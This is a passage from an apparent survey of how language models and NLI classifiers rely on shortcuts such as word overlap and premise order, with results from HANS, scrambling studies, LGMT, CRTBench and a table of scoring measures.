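|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | The woman is more cheerful than the man. | The man is more cheerful than the woman. | 50.37% |
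| "More" and "less" | The man is less cheerful than the woman. | The woman is less cheerful than the man. | 50.35% |
| "Not" | The man is not more cheerful than the woman. | The woman is not more cheerful than the man. | 45.24% |

The two hypotheses in each row have the same words, so a model that ignores word order must give both the same answer and can't score above 50%. InferSent, a sentence encoder trained on SNLI, also scored no higher than 50%, although it scored 84.8% on SNLI's test set.

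When the two sentences had the same words, InferSent mostly answered "entailment". When the hypothesis had "less" or an added "not", it leaned towards "contradiction". Both tendencies match SNLI, where 61.2% of the pairs with opposite words and 58.4% of the pairs with a negation are contradictions, compared with 33.3% of all pairs. Among the 1,000 SNLI pairs with the highest word overlap, 50.8% are entailments, 40.7% are neutral and only 8.5% are contradictions. These shares better explain why InferSent missed contradictions than why it preferred "entailment" to "neutral".

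InferSent used word order to some extent, but incorrectly. In the "not" pairs, it predicted "entailment" more often for the contradictions than for the true entailments. The contradictions mention the woman and the man in the same order as the premise, so a change of order may have made InferSent less likely to predict entailment.

### The three rules behind HANS

Comparisons are only one kind of sentence. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, covered many more in a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). They suspected that models follow one or more of three rules:

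- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

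Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence has full overlap. In the counts for MultiNLI's training data below, the first row therefore includes the second, and the second includes the third.

| Rule | Pairs where it gives the right label | Pairs where it gives the wrong label | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
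| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Subtracting the second row from the first leaves the pairs in which the hypothesis isn't just an unbroken stretch of the premise. The overlap rule is right for 884 of these pairs and wrong for 189, an accuracy of 82%. It is therefore least reliable where the words have moved or separated, which is also where word order matters most.

A model may not learn much even from the 261 counterexamples. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning a second shortcut, that a missing "not" means contradiction. That leaves 128 pairs out of 392,702, or about one in 3,000. One example is "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

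### How the items were built

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of the three rules, five where the rule gives the right label and five where it gives the wrong one. A program filled each template with different words to make 1,000 items, 30,000 in total. For example, the template "The N1 P the N2 V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb, produced the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran", with the hypothesis "The actor ran". They kept the three groups separate, so a hypothesis in the lexical overlap group is never a subsequence of its premise, and one in the subsequence group is never a constituent of its premise.

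The nouns and verbs also had to make sense in any combination. If the premise were "The student read the book", a model could reject "The book read the student" just because books don't read. It can't do this with judges, actors and lawyers, who can all pay, call or help each other.

Second, each verb had to occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data in every grammatical pattern that the item required. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could hardly learn this from training data in which "believed" only took a person as its object.

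HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues merged contradiction and neutral because the difference was often unclear, as it is in the example where the judge and the actor swap roles. They tested classifiers that still chose among three labels, and counted either "contradiction" or "neutral" as non-entailment.

### What the 2019 classifiers got wrong

The four classifiers tested were Decomposable Attention, ESIM, SPINN and BERT, all trained on MultiNLI. Decomposable Attention matches words without using their order, ESIM processes them in sequence, and SPINN combines phrases according to a grammatical analysis of the sentence.

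| Model | MultiNLI | HANS entailments (average) | Non-entailments: lexical overlap | Non-entailments: subsequence | Non-entailments: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 95% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 97% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models were nearly perfect where the rules give the right label, but scored far below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels where the rules give the wrong one. Averaging over all of HANS would hide this pattern. BERT's overall accuracy was about 55%, which is close to chance, even though its answers were very consistent.

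SPINN did best on the subsequence items, perhaps because its grammatical analysis doesn't treat "the actor danced" as a unit in "The doctor near the actor danced".

BERT's results for each kind of non-entailment vary a lot:

| Group | Premise | Hypothesis | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% |
| | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% |
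| | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 18% |
| | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 25% |
| | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 39% |
| Subsequence | The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. | 0% |
| | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. | The senator saw the actor. | 1% |
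| | The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | 2% |
| | The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 6% |
| | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. | The actors presented the doctors. | 10% |
| Constituent | If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | 0% |
| | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 1% |
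| | Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | 8% |
| | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | 22% |
| | If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced. | The doctor resigned. | 49% |

The second row has the same structure as the role-swapped judge and actor item. BERT answered all items of this kind incorrectly, and it correctly answered all the matching items in which the hypothesis does follow from a passive premise. A model that doesn't distinguish who helped whom would give the same answers.

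BERT scored 39% on non-entailments with "and", but it also rejected 23% of the true entailments with "and", such as "The secretaries saw the actors" from a premise saying that they saw the scientists and the actors. Much of the 39% may therefore come from a general tendency not to answer "entailment" for such sentences.

The 49% on clauses after "if" and similar words is better evidence that BERT learned something. BERT accepted the clause after words such as "because" almost every time, as it should, but only about half the time after "if" or "unless". It also did slightly better with "said that" than the constituent rule would. However, it always accepted the main clause of a conditional sentence, even though that clause depends on the condition too. For example, "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" doesn't tell us whether the lawyer danced.

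*UNMASK* (2026) also found that BERT fails on HANS. With ordinary training, BERT scored 84.6% on MultiNLI and 52.4% on HANS. It correctly labeled only 9.5% of the non-entailments in the lexical overlap group, though this figure varied widely between training runs.

### Do people make the same errors?

A model's low score is weak evidence of shortcuts if people also find the sentences confusing. McCoy and colleagues therefore asked 95 crowdworkers and three linguists unfamiliar with HANS to label a sample of its items. The crowdworkers averaged 76% accuracy and the linguists 97%.

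Untrained readers found HANS harder than MultiNLI, scoring 76% on HANS, while crowdworkers in an earlier study scored 92% on MultiNLI. The 76% also comes from the more careful workers, since McCoy and colleagues excluded another 105 who had failed at least one of ten easy control items. Some of this difficulty was predictable from a 2001 experiment in which people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some then said that Jerry had played the violin. The HANS sentence "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived" can be misread in the same way.

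But the crowdworkers' errors were balanced. They got 75% of the entailments and 77% of the non-entailments right. If they had followed the overlap rule, they would have made nearly all their errors on the non-entailments, as the models did. The difference is clearer if we compare how often each accepted a hypothesis:

| | Accepted when it followed | Accepted when it didn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
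| Crowdworkers | 75% | 23% | 52 points |
| BERT | 97% | 88% | 9 points |

BERT accepted more of the true entailments than people did, but only because it accepted almost everything.

Similar error rates on both labels are consistent with inattention or occasional misreading. Workers who guessed on half of the items and got the rest right would score 75% on both labels. People could still be taking the shortcut on some structures, as the violin example suggests, and an average over all the structures would not show it. The linguists' 97% is better evidence that the labels are reasonable, although it comes from only three people.

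### Objections to HANS

HANS's sentences come from templates, and nobody would write most of them. The 1,000 items from one template are also nearly identical, so BERT's 0% accuracy on the subject-object swaps is closer to one finding than to 1,000. McCoy and colleagues reply that templates let them guarantee every hypothesis is plausible, which they couldn't do by editing existing sentences.

They also tested BERT on Dasgupta and colleagues' comparisons, which use different vocabulary and a sentence structure not found in HANS. BERT got all of the entailments right, but only 28% of the non-entailments in the short sentences and 26% in the long ones. The failure therefore extends beyond the HANS templates, though the comparisons also come from templates. Neither set shows how often the problem would arise in ordinary text. In MultiNLI, pairs with full word overlap but no entailment are so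 rare that a model could get every one wrong and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy.

The small number of sentence types is a more serious limitation when comparing averages. With only 15 kinds of non-entailment, the average depends heavily on which ones the tester chose. BERT would have scored about 44% on a test made only of its two best types and 0% on one made of its worst four, so the results for individual types are more useful than the totals. The choice of types may also explain why BERT did worse on the subsequence group than on the constituent group, although the constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the subsequence items may just be harder, or that BERT follows the broad rule but has learned some exceptions to it.

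Merging the two non-entailment labels makes little difference to the results. McCoy and colleagues also tried adding the probabilities of "contradiction" and "neutral", and training the models with the two labels merged, and got similar scores both times. If anything, merging helps a three-label classifier, because random guessing would score 67% on the non-entailments. But with the labels merged, HANS can't show whether a model rejects a hypothesis for the right reason. A model that treats "probably" as introducing a contradiction is still marked correct.

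That item is also questionable because entailment in NLI usually requires only that the hypothesis is most likely true, so "The artists saw the authors" arguably does follow from the premise that they *probably* did. The same argument applies more weakly to the tourists' statement about the lawyer. HANS follows a stricter standard than the data the classifiers learned from, so errors on these two types are poor evidence of a shortcut. The subject-object swaps and passives don't have this problem, and BERT got all of them wrong.

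HANS also lacks a control for the length and style of its sentences. Since every hypothesis has full overlap, a model that predicted "entailment" for any pair of short, simple sentences would get the same scores as one that followed the overlap rule. The four models don't always predict "entailment", because they did well on MultiNLI, but they might do so for sentences like these. Adding pairs with little overlap, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The doctor danced", would show whether the models respond to overlap or to short, simple sentences.

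### Scrambled word order

Swapping a sentence's subject and object produces another good sentence, which random reordering almost never does. Sinha and colleagues made 100 scrambled versions of each test pair, with no word left in its original position. For pairs it had originally labelled correctly, RoBERTa gave the same label to 71% of the scrambled versions on MultiNLI and 77% on SNLI. The figure for InferSent on MultiNLI was 84%.

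RoBERTa gave the correct label to 38% of the scrambled versions of sentence pairs that it had originally got wrong. A model that ignored word order would have kept its original answers, so RoBERTa's answers depended on word order to some extent, though not in a way that suggests understanding. Keeping some neighbouring words together explains only part of its success, because accuracy was still 66% on the versions that kept the fewest neighbouring words together.

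Two NLI experts labelled 200 scrambled pairs and scored 58% and 38%. Sinha and colleagues report that the experts did much worse than RoBERTa, but they had selected only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so its score was 100% by design. On the half of the pairs whose unscrambled originals RoBERTa had also labelled correctly, the better expert scored 65%, not far below RoBERTa's usual 71%. Evidently, people can also make a decent guess from the words alone.

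*NLI Data Sanity Check* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2021) deleted words instead of reordering them. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 83.7% to 69.8% with all nouns removed, and to 52.9% when only nouns and verbs remained. The shortened sentences often make no sense to a reader, so BERT must get much of its remaining accuracy from something other than their meaning.

On this evidence, current language models are less tolerant of scrambling. The six models for which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report shuffling results kept 32–52% of their above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI. By the same measure, RoBERTa kept about 60% in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, although the procedures differed slightly. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis shuffled three-word chunks instead of single words, the language models kept 50–72%.

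On ANLI, the same models kept only 2–26% after single words were shuffled. RoBERTa also fell to chance on ANLI's first round in the earlier experiment. A model's score after scrambling therefore depends heavily on the dataset, and a high score may mostly mean that the benchmark's labels are easy to guess from its words.

Failing HANS is an error, because its sentences are intact and their word order determines the correct label. Scrambled pairs have no correct label, so a model that keeps the original one hasn't made a mistake.

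Doing well on one test also doesn't guarantee doing well on the other. In *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023), a BERT classifier with an extra label for invalid input learned to flag scrambled pairs, including pairs from ANLI, a dataset it hadn't been trained on. BERT can therefore detect scrambled word order when trained to, but this ability alone doesn't help with HANS, where the sentences are intact. The paper reports that the training also made shortcuts less of a problem, which the ability to detect scrambled sentences wouldn't explain by itself.

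### Prompted language models on HANS

In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tested GPT-4o on HANS by asking it to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the hypothesis follows. It scored 82% both without examples and with five, above the crowdworkers' 76% but well below the linguists' 97%. The paper also cites a score of 75% for GPT-3.5 from He and colleagues. Min and colleagues' own BERT classifiers averaged 52% over ten training runs.

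They don't report GPT-4o's accuracy separately for each label, and an overall score can't show whether a model follows the overlap rule. For BERT, they report that it answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the items. Together with its overall accuracy, this implies that it got about 97% of the entailments and 7% of the non-entailments right. With the same figure for GPT-4o, readers could have worked out its accuracy on each label.

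Half of the HANS items are entailments, so even if GPT-4o got all of them right, it must have got about 64% of the non-entailments right to reach 82% overall. Even in this worst case, it relied far less on overlap than BERT did.

Another part of the experiment gives an upper limit on GPT-4o's accuracy on non-entailments. When Min and colleagues added a formal representation of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose to 87% and it answered "No" 1,759 more times. If they used all 30,000 items, it wrongly accepted about 1,600 fewer hypotheses than before and wrongly rejected about 130 more. With the plain sentences, it must therefore have wrongly accepted at least a tenth of the 15,000 non-entailments, so its accuracy on them was between 64% and about 90%.

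GPT-4o made some of the errors that the overlap rule predicts, but it isn't clear whether it made those more often than it rejected true entailments. At 64%, nearly all its mistakes would fit the rule, while at 90% most would be rejections of true entailments.

Memorisation may also have inflated the score. McCoy and colleagues put HANS and its labels in a public repository in 2019, and their paper lists the templates with examples. GPT-4o may well have seen some of this material in training, and Min and colleagues didn't check whether it had. Five labelled examples from HANS didn't raise its score, but this doesn't show whether it had seen the items before.

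GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is also a poor guide to the models of 2026. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested several 2026 models but didn't run HANS, and they mention that their analysis may have missed lexical overlap as a cue. Their new, cue-free items don't show what the models do when every word of a false hypothesis is in the premise. These results therefore don't clearly show how much the newest models rely on overlap.

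Creating a new test would take little effort. A tester could fill the existing templates with new words or, preferably, write new sentence structures, since a model may have learned the published ones. The tester would then need to report accuracy separately for entailments and non-entailments.

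## Reordering clauses and rewriting into logically equivalent forms

Testers can also reorder clauses without changing their wording. "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" becomes "The senator ran before the actor slept". This doesn't change the correct label for any hypothesis, because "before" moves with its clause and still shows which event came first.

Swapping the clauses in "He fell ill and took the medicine" is riskier. Because "and" doesn't specify which event came first, readers infer the sequence from the order of the clauses. "He took the medicine and fell ill" suggests a different sequence, and perhaps that the medicine made him ill. In logic, "p and q" is equivalent to "q and p", so someone labeling by logic alone would give both versions the same labels. But NLI labels follow what people would typically infer, and most people would probably infer "He was ill when he took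 the medicine" only from the original. The hypothesis "He took the medicine" follows from both versions.

Reordering therefore preserves the label if the hypothesis doesn't depend on anything that only the position of the clauses conveys.

| Original | Reordered | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the actor slept, the senator ran. | The senator ran before the actor slept. | Yes, because "before" moved with its clause. |
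| The judge is tall and the actor is short. | The actor is short and the judge is tall. | Yes, because these are lasting states with no sequence. |
| He fell ill and took the medicine. | He took the medicine and fell ill. | Only if the hypothesis doesn't depend on the sequence. |
| The actor thanked the judge, and then she left. | Then she left, and the actor thanked the judge. | No, because "then" and "she" refer back. |
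| Before the actor slept, the senator ran. | Before the senator ran, the actor slept. | No, because the clauses changed places and "before" didn't. |

The unsafe rewrite in the last row is useful to test alongside the safe one in the first because it changes the label. It uses the same words as the original but reverses the order of events, so a model that gives the same answer for the original and both rewrites is probably ignoring "before".

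### Changing the order of the premises

The same rule applies to whole sentences. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024), Chen, Chi and colleagues reordered the sentences of 220 school mathematics problems. They left out problems that couldn't be safely reordered, such as those that describe events in causal order, and checked by hand that the answers hadn't changed. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0% and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%.

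In one problem, Thomas withdraws 50 bills, loses ten "while getting home" and then spends half of "the remaining bills". The reordered version mentions the loss last, and a model subtracted the ten bills at the end, getting 290 instead of 240. It treated the order of the sentences as the order of events, although "while getting home" shows when the loss happened. However, "the remaining bills" now comes before any mention of a loss, so a person might misread the problem too. The drops in accuracy may also be larger than random reordering would cause, because Chen and colleagues found candidate problems by having a program try different orders until a model failed.

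Their logic problems avoid these difficulties, because a set of rules has the same consequences in any order. The rules use nonsense words, as in "If fum, then wozz", and the model has to write out a valid proof of a conclusion. Chen and colleagues measured how closely the rules followed the order of the proof with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of rules in proof order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

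A value of 1 means the rules appear in the order the proof uses them, −1 means they appear in reverse order, and values near 0 mean the order is unrelated to the proof. The table shows the percentage of valid proofs for problems with twelve rules, all needed for the proof.

| Model | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | τ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
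| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The models tended to use the rules in the order they appeared in. When the next rule didn't apply yet, they often invented the fact it needed. Following the listed order is a shortcut that works only when the rules happen to be listed in the order they are needed.

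A test that scored only the labels would have missed much of this. PaLM 2-L wrongly said that the conclusion couldn't be proved in 0.5% of problems in proof order and 1.0% in reverse order. Its other errors were invented rules or facts, in proofs that presumably still reached the right conclusion, so its label accuracy would have been about 99% in both orders.

These models date from 2023. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) found much smaller order effects in newer ones. They gave each model sentences stating who stands directly in front of whom in a line of 4 to 1,024 people, then asked whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. Shuffling the sentences changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting "Amy is in front of Bob" as "Bob is behind Amy" throughout lowered accuracy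 by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort.

Premise order matters unusually little in this task, though, because a person at the end of the line appears in only one premise, and a model can answer from that premise without following the chain. In the original phrasing, the person named first is also always the one in front. Some of the drop after rewriting may come from models that relied on this cue, and some from trouble converting "behind" into "in front of".

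Reordering can improve or worsen a model's performance. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), putting the specific premise before the general one helped GPT-4o on one type of inference but hurt GPT-4 Turbo. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reversing the premises prevented fallacies in most of the models tested, and that people show order effects too. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that the order of the conditions affected reasoning models on every type of problem, although shuffling improved their results on one.

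### Syllogisms in four versions

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, combined changes of premise order with changes of wording. They wrote 40 syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) and made three more versions of each: one with nonsense words, such as "All blargs are zimons", one with the premises switched, and one with both changes. They asked 14 models whether each conclusion followed, using four prompting methods and three settings for randomness. Here are the average results for six of the models:

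| Model | Accuracy | Same answer to all four versions | Same answer to real and nonsense words | Same answer to real and nonsense words, premises switched in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5% | 96.5% | 97.1% | 98.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | 89.0% | 92.1% | 91.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 66.2% | 81.0% | 78.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | 51.9% | 75.6% | 62.1% |
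| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | 75.0% | 92.1% | 81.7% |

The last column measures the effect of nonsense words again, because both versions it compares have the same premise order, although Poddar and colleagues treat it as a measure of robustness to premise order. None of their figures isolates premise order, but the column for all four versions sets an upper limit on its effect, since the four answers can't all agree if switching the premises changes an answer. Switching therefore changed at most 1.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to the syllogisms with real words, and at most 48.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's.

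Llama 3.2 3B was more consistent than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, but mainly because it rejected almost everything. It accepted only 16.2% of the valid syllogisms.

This habit also casts doubt on another of their findings, an apparent tendency to judge arguments by plausibility. Twelve of the 14 models did better when an argument's validity matched the believability of its conclusion. But Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, and their totals imply that 64 of the 82 matching items are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 others. A model that rejected everything would therefore seem to have a belief bias of 52 points, not far from Llama 3.2 3B's 47. The two models with a negative bias accepted too many conclusions.

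### Rewriting through logic

A more thorough way to rewrite a premise is to translate it into first-order logic, apply a law of equivalence, and translate the result back into English. First-order logic is a formal language with symbols for "all" (∀), "some" (∃), "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→).

| Law | Equivalence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraposition | P → Q ≡ ¬Q → ¬P | If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced. | If the lawyer didn't dance, the doctor didn't resign. |
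| De Morgan | ¬(P ∧ Q) ≡ ¬P ∨ ¬Q | The judge and the actor didn't both leave. | The judge didn't leave or the actor didn't leave. |
| Implication elimination | ∀x (P(x) → Q(x)) ≡ ∀x (¬P(x) ∨ Q(x)) | All citizens of Lawton Park use the zip code 98199. | Everyone either isn't a citizen of Lawton Park or uses the zip code 98199. |

Equivalent formulas are true in the same situations, so they entail the same conclusions, but the English sentences that express them may not be equivalent. Another premise in the Lawton Park example, which comes from Zhou and colleagues, is that Daniel uses the zip code 98199. If a reader takes "either … or" to mean "one but not both", it follows that Daniel is a citizen of Lawton Park, which the original premises leave open. The ambiguity doesn't change the answer to their item, because its conclusion is about somebody else.

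The LGMT method has 20 transformations in four groups, which change the logical form of a statement, the names and predicates, the set of premises, or the conclusion. The paper uses contraposition as its introductory example, but it isn't one of the 20. The researchers applied the transformations to three logic datasets, which produced 76,298 pairs of original and rewritten items, and sampled 3,091 of those pairs. One transformation didn't apply to any of the items, so the results cover 19.

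They tested GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek Chat and two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner. When asked to reason step by step, without worked examples, the models changed between 20.8% (Claude) and 29.4% (DeepSeek Reasoner) of their answers. These are the flip rates for ten of the transformations:

| Transformation | Average of six models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Split a premise in two | 13.9% | 6.0–18.5% |
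| Reorder the premises | 14.8% | 8.5–21.0% |
| Add an irrelevant premise | 14.8% | 8.5–21.5% |
| Replace "if" with "or" | 26.5% | 25.0–28.5% |
| Move negations inward (including De Morgan) | 32.3% | 27.5–37.0% |
| Add "and" plus a true statement to the conclusion | 30.4% | 22.5–44.0% |
| Add "or" plus a false statement to the conclusion | 37.5% | 23.5–53.0% |
| Negate the conclusion twice | 33.4% | 28.0–47.5% |
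| Rename people and things | 32.1% | 28.5–35.5% |
| Replace predicates with codes | 34.0% | 25.0–38.5% |

The study does not report how often answers flip when an item is unchanged, so some of the 14–15% flip rate for the mildest changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Many items were also hard, with 65–74% accuracy on the originals. GPT-5.2's figures imply that it changed 22.5% of its right answers and 38.5% of its wrong ones, so some of the flips were probably close decisions.

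The higher rates for additions to the conclusion are better evidence of a surface effect. Adding "or five times five equals one" requires almost no extra reasoning, yet it changed more answers than moving negations did. The additions resemble the tautologies in Naik and colleagues' stress tests, and in both cases it is unclear whether the model's answers change because of a particular cue or because the text is odd.

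### How reliable are LGMT's reported failures?

Zhou and colleagues audited 360 of the 4,613 reported flips. GPT-5.4 first checked whether each rewrite matched its formula and flagged 54 cases. People then read those cases and found four faulty rewrites and one misread answer, so about 1.4% of the audited flips were false reports.

This rate is probably too low. Nobody read the 306 cases that GPT-5.4 passed. The audit also compared each rewrite with the transformed formula, not the original English, so it couldn't detect cases where the initial formula misrepresented the English.

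The paper's main example of a renaming failure has this problem. In the original, a text summarisation model "is trained with machine learning algorithms", and the other premises rule out every kind except supervised learning, so it follows that supervised learning trains the model. But the formula means only that *if* something trains the model, it is a machine learning algorithm, not that anything does. After the renaming, all the premises are statements about "all x", while the conclusion is that a suitable x exists. The tested model correctly answered "true" for the original and "unknown" for the renamed version.

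It isn't clear how many other flips have this cause. Codes such as "Pre4" also make the text much harder to read, so the 34% for replaced predicates is weak evidence that models reason from word meanings rather than logical form.

Zhou and colleagues tested prompts with and without worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, in all four combinations. Reasoning alone raised DeepSeek Reasoner's flip rate from 20.7% to 29.4%, but it also raised the share of pairs on which the model got both versions right, from 49.9% to 56.7%. Both figures could rise because, without reasoning, the model had more often given the same wrong answer to both versions. Adding examples to reasoning lowered the flip rate to 20.5% and raised the share with both right to 69.8%. This combination also gave GPT-5.2 and Claude their best results, but Llama and DeepSeek Chat flipped more often with it than with examples alone.

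### CRTBench

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, used much easier questions. Their benchmark, CRTBench, has 350 families, each with an original question and four rewrites. The models answered "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". In the table, "high" means high reasoning effort, and the last three columns show how often a model got both the original and that column's rewrite right.

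| Model | Accuracy on originals | Family consistency | Passive voice | Contraposition | Double negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 98.7% | 72.4% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (high) | 96.0% | 85.4% | 98.0% | 94.5% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 98.7% | 93.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4 (high) | 92.9% | 86.6% | 99.0% | 93.4% | 95.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 94.0% | 92.8% | 93.1% |
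| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 94.3% | 95.9% | 96.0% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.0% |

Some of the gap between the first two columns is unavoidable because family consistency requires five right answers, but GPT-5.4-mini's gap is far larger than the others'. o4-mini was almost perfectly consistent here but flipped on 22% of LGMT's pairs, which shows how much these rates depend on item difficulty.

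More reasoning didn't change GPT-5.4's overall consistency, because large gains and losses cancelled out. Its consistency rose from 50% to 94% on nested negation and from 84% to 98% on conditional fallacies, such as concluding that an animal is a dog because all dogs are mammals and it is a mammal. On quantifier questions, which involve "all" and "some", it fell from 92% to 20%. GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to five of the 250 quantifier questions without reasoning and to 119 with it. All of these answers were wrong according to Gu and Chen's labels.

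Rewriting can't be the main cause of this collapse, because GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to 24 of the 50 original questions. Gu and Chen attribute it to excessive caution. The model may instead have applied a stricter standard than the one used for the labels. In modern logic, "All unicorns are white" is true if there are no unicorns, so it doesn't entail "Some unicorns are white". If the questions require inferring "some" from "all" in this way, "Cannot be determined" is a defensible answer. This is a guess, because the paper's sample families don't include a quantifier question.

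### Equivalent forms can differ in difficulty

Gu and Chen conclude from the gap between passive voice and contraposition that logical changes, not surface changes, cause the inconsistency. But the contrapositive version can require more reasoning than the original. In one example, the original premises are that the ground is wet if it is raining and that it is raining, so it follows directly that the ground is wet. The rewritten rule is "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". To reach the same answer, the model has to infer that dry ground would mean no rain, which contradicts the second premise.

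A model could know that the two rules are equivalent and still make more mistakes on the longer route. A tester can separate this difficulty from a problem with the negative wording by varying both the rule and the question:

| Rule | It is raining. Is the ground wet? | The ground is not wet. Is it raining? |
|---|---|---|
| If it is raining, the ground is wet. | direct | extra step |
| If the ground is not wet, it is not raining. | extra step | direct |

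Errors should increase across the bottom row if the negative rule is the problem, and in the two cells that require the extra step if that step is the problem. Gu and Chen's example compares only the two cells in the left column, where both explanations predict the same result. GPT-5.4-mini's improvement from 72.4% to 94.5% with more reasoning fits the extra-step explanation somewhat better, since reasoning lets the model work through that step. The gains on nested negation also suggest difficulty with the logic, because each "not" adds an operation to track.

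Some of the rewrites don't match their names. For "Is it true that cats are mammals?", the contrapositive version asks whether a claim that cats are not mammals would be incorrect. The answer is the same, but the question isn't a contrapositive because the original has no "if". The passive version of a question about dogs begins "Being a dog is sufficient for being a mammal", which isn't in the passive voice. Gu and Chen checked the questions and labels by hand, so the expected answers may well be right, but the 26-point gap doesn't cleanly measure the difference between contraposition and passive voice.

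A cleaner test for surface effects changes the vocabulary but keeps the steps of the inference. Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" in the same problems. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.1% on the original phrasing to 70.9%, and it answered "yes" to 78% of the questions, although only half of the correct answers were "yes". The logic was identical, so the wording must have caused the drop.

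Reasoning also helped in their experiment. On lines of up to 1,024 people, described with "in front of" and "behind", GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 77.1% without reasoning to 99.9% at high effort, and it scored 99.4% on the rewritten versions. In a separate test with 2,048 people, it got 94.0% of the originals right at high effort, but 65.0% of the rewrites. That test also presented the premises differently, so the longer line may not be the only reason for the lower scores.

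## Scoring the results

A tester can score a model's answers to a set of items and their rewrites in several ways, and the choice can make the same answers look stable or fragile. The studies described so far mostly use four measures. In the formulas below, N is the number of items, x₀ is the original version of an item, and x₁ to xₖ are its rewrites. The model's answer to version j is f(xⱼ), and yⱼ is the correct label for that version.

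| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy change | (items with f(x₁) = y₁ − items with f(x₀) = y₀) / N | Does the model do better or worse on the rewrites overall? |
| Flip rate | items with f(x₁) ≠ f(x₀) / N | How often does one change of wording change the answer? |
| Any-of-k flip rate | items with f(xⱼ) ≠ f(x₀) for at least one j from 1 to k / N | How often can somebody change the answer by trying k wordings? |
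| Family consistency | items with f(xⱼ) = yⱼ for every j from 0 to k / N | How often does the model get every version right? |

The two flip rates make sense only for label-preserving rewrites. Family consistency also works for label-changing rewrites, because each version has its own correct label.

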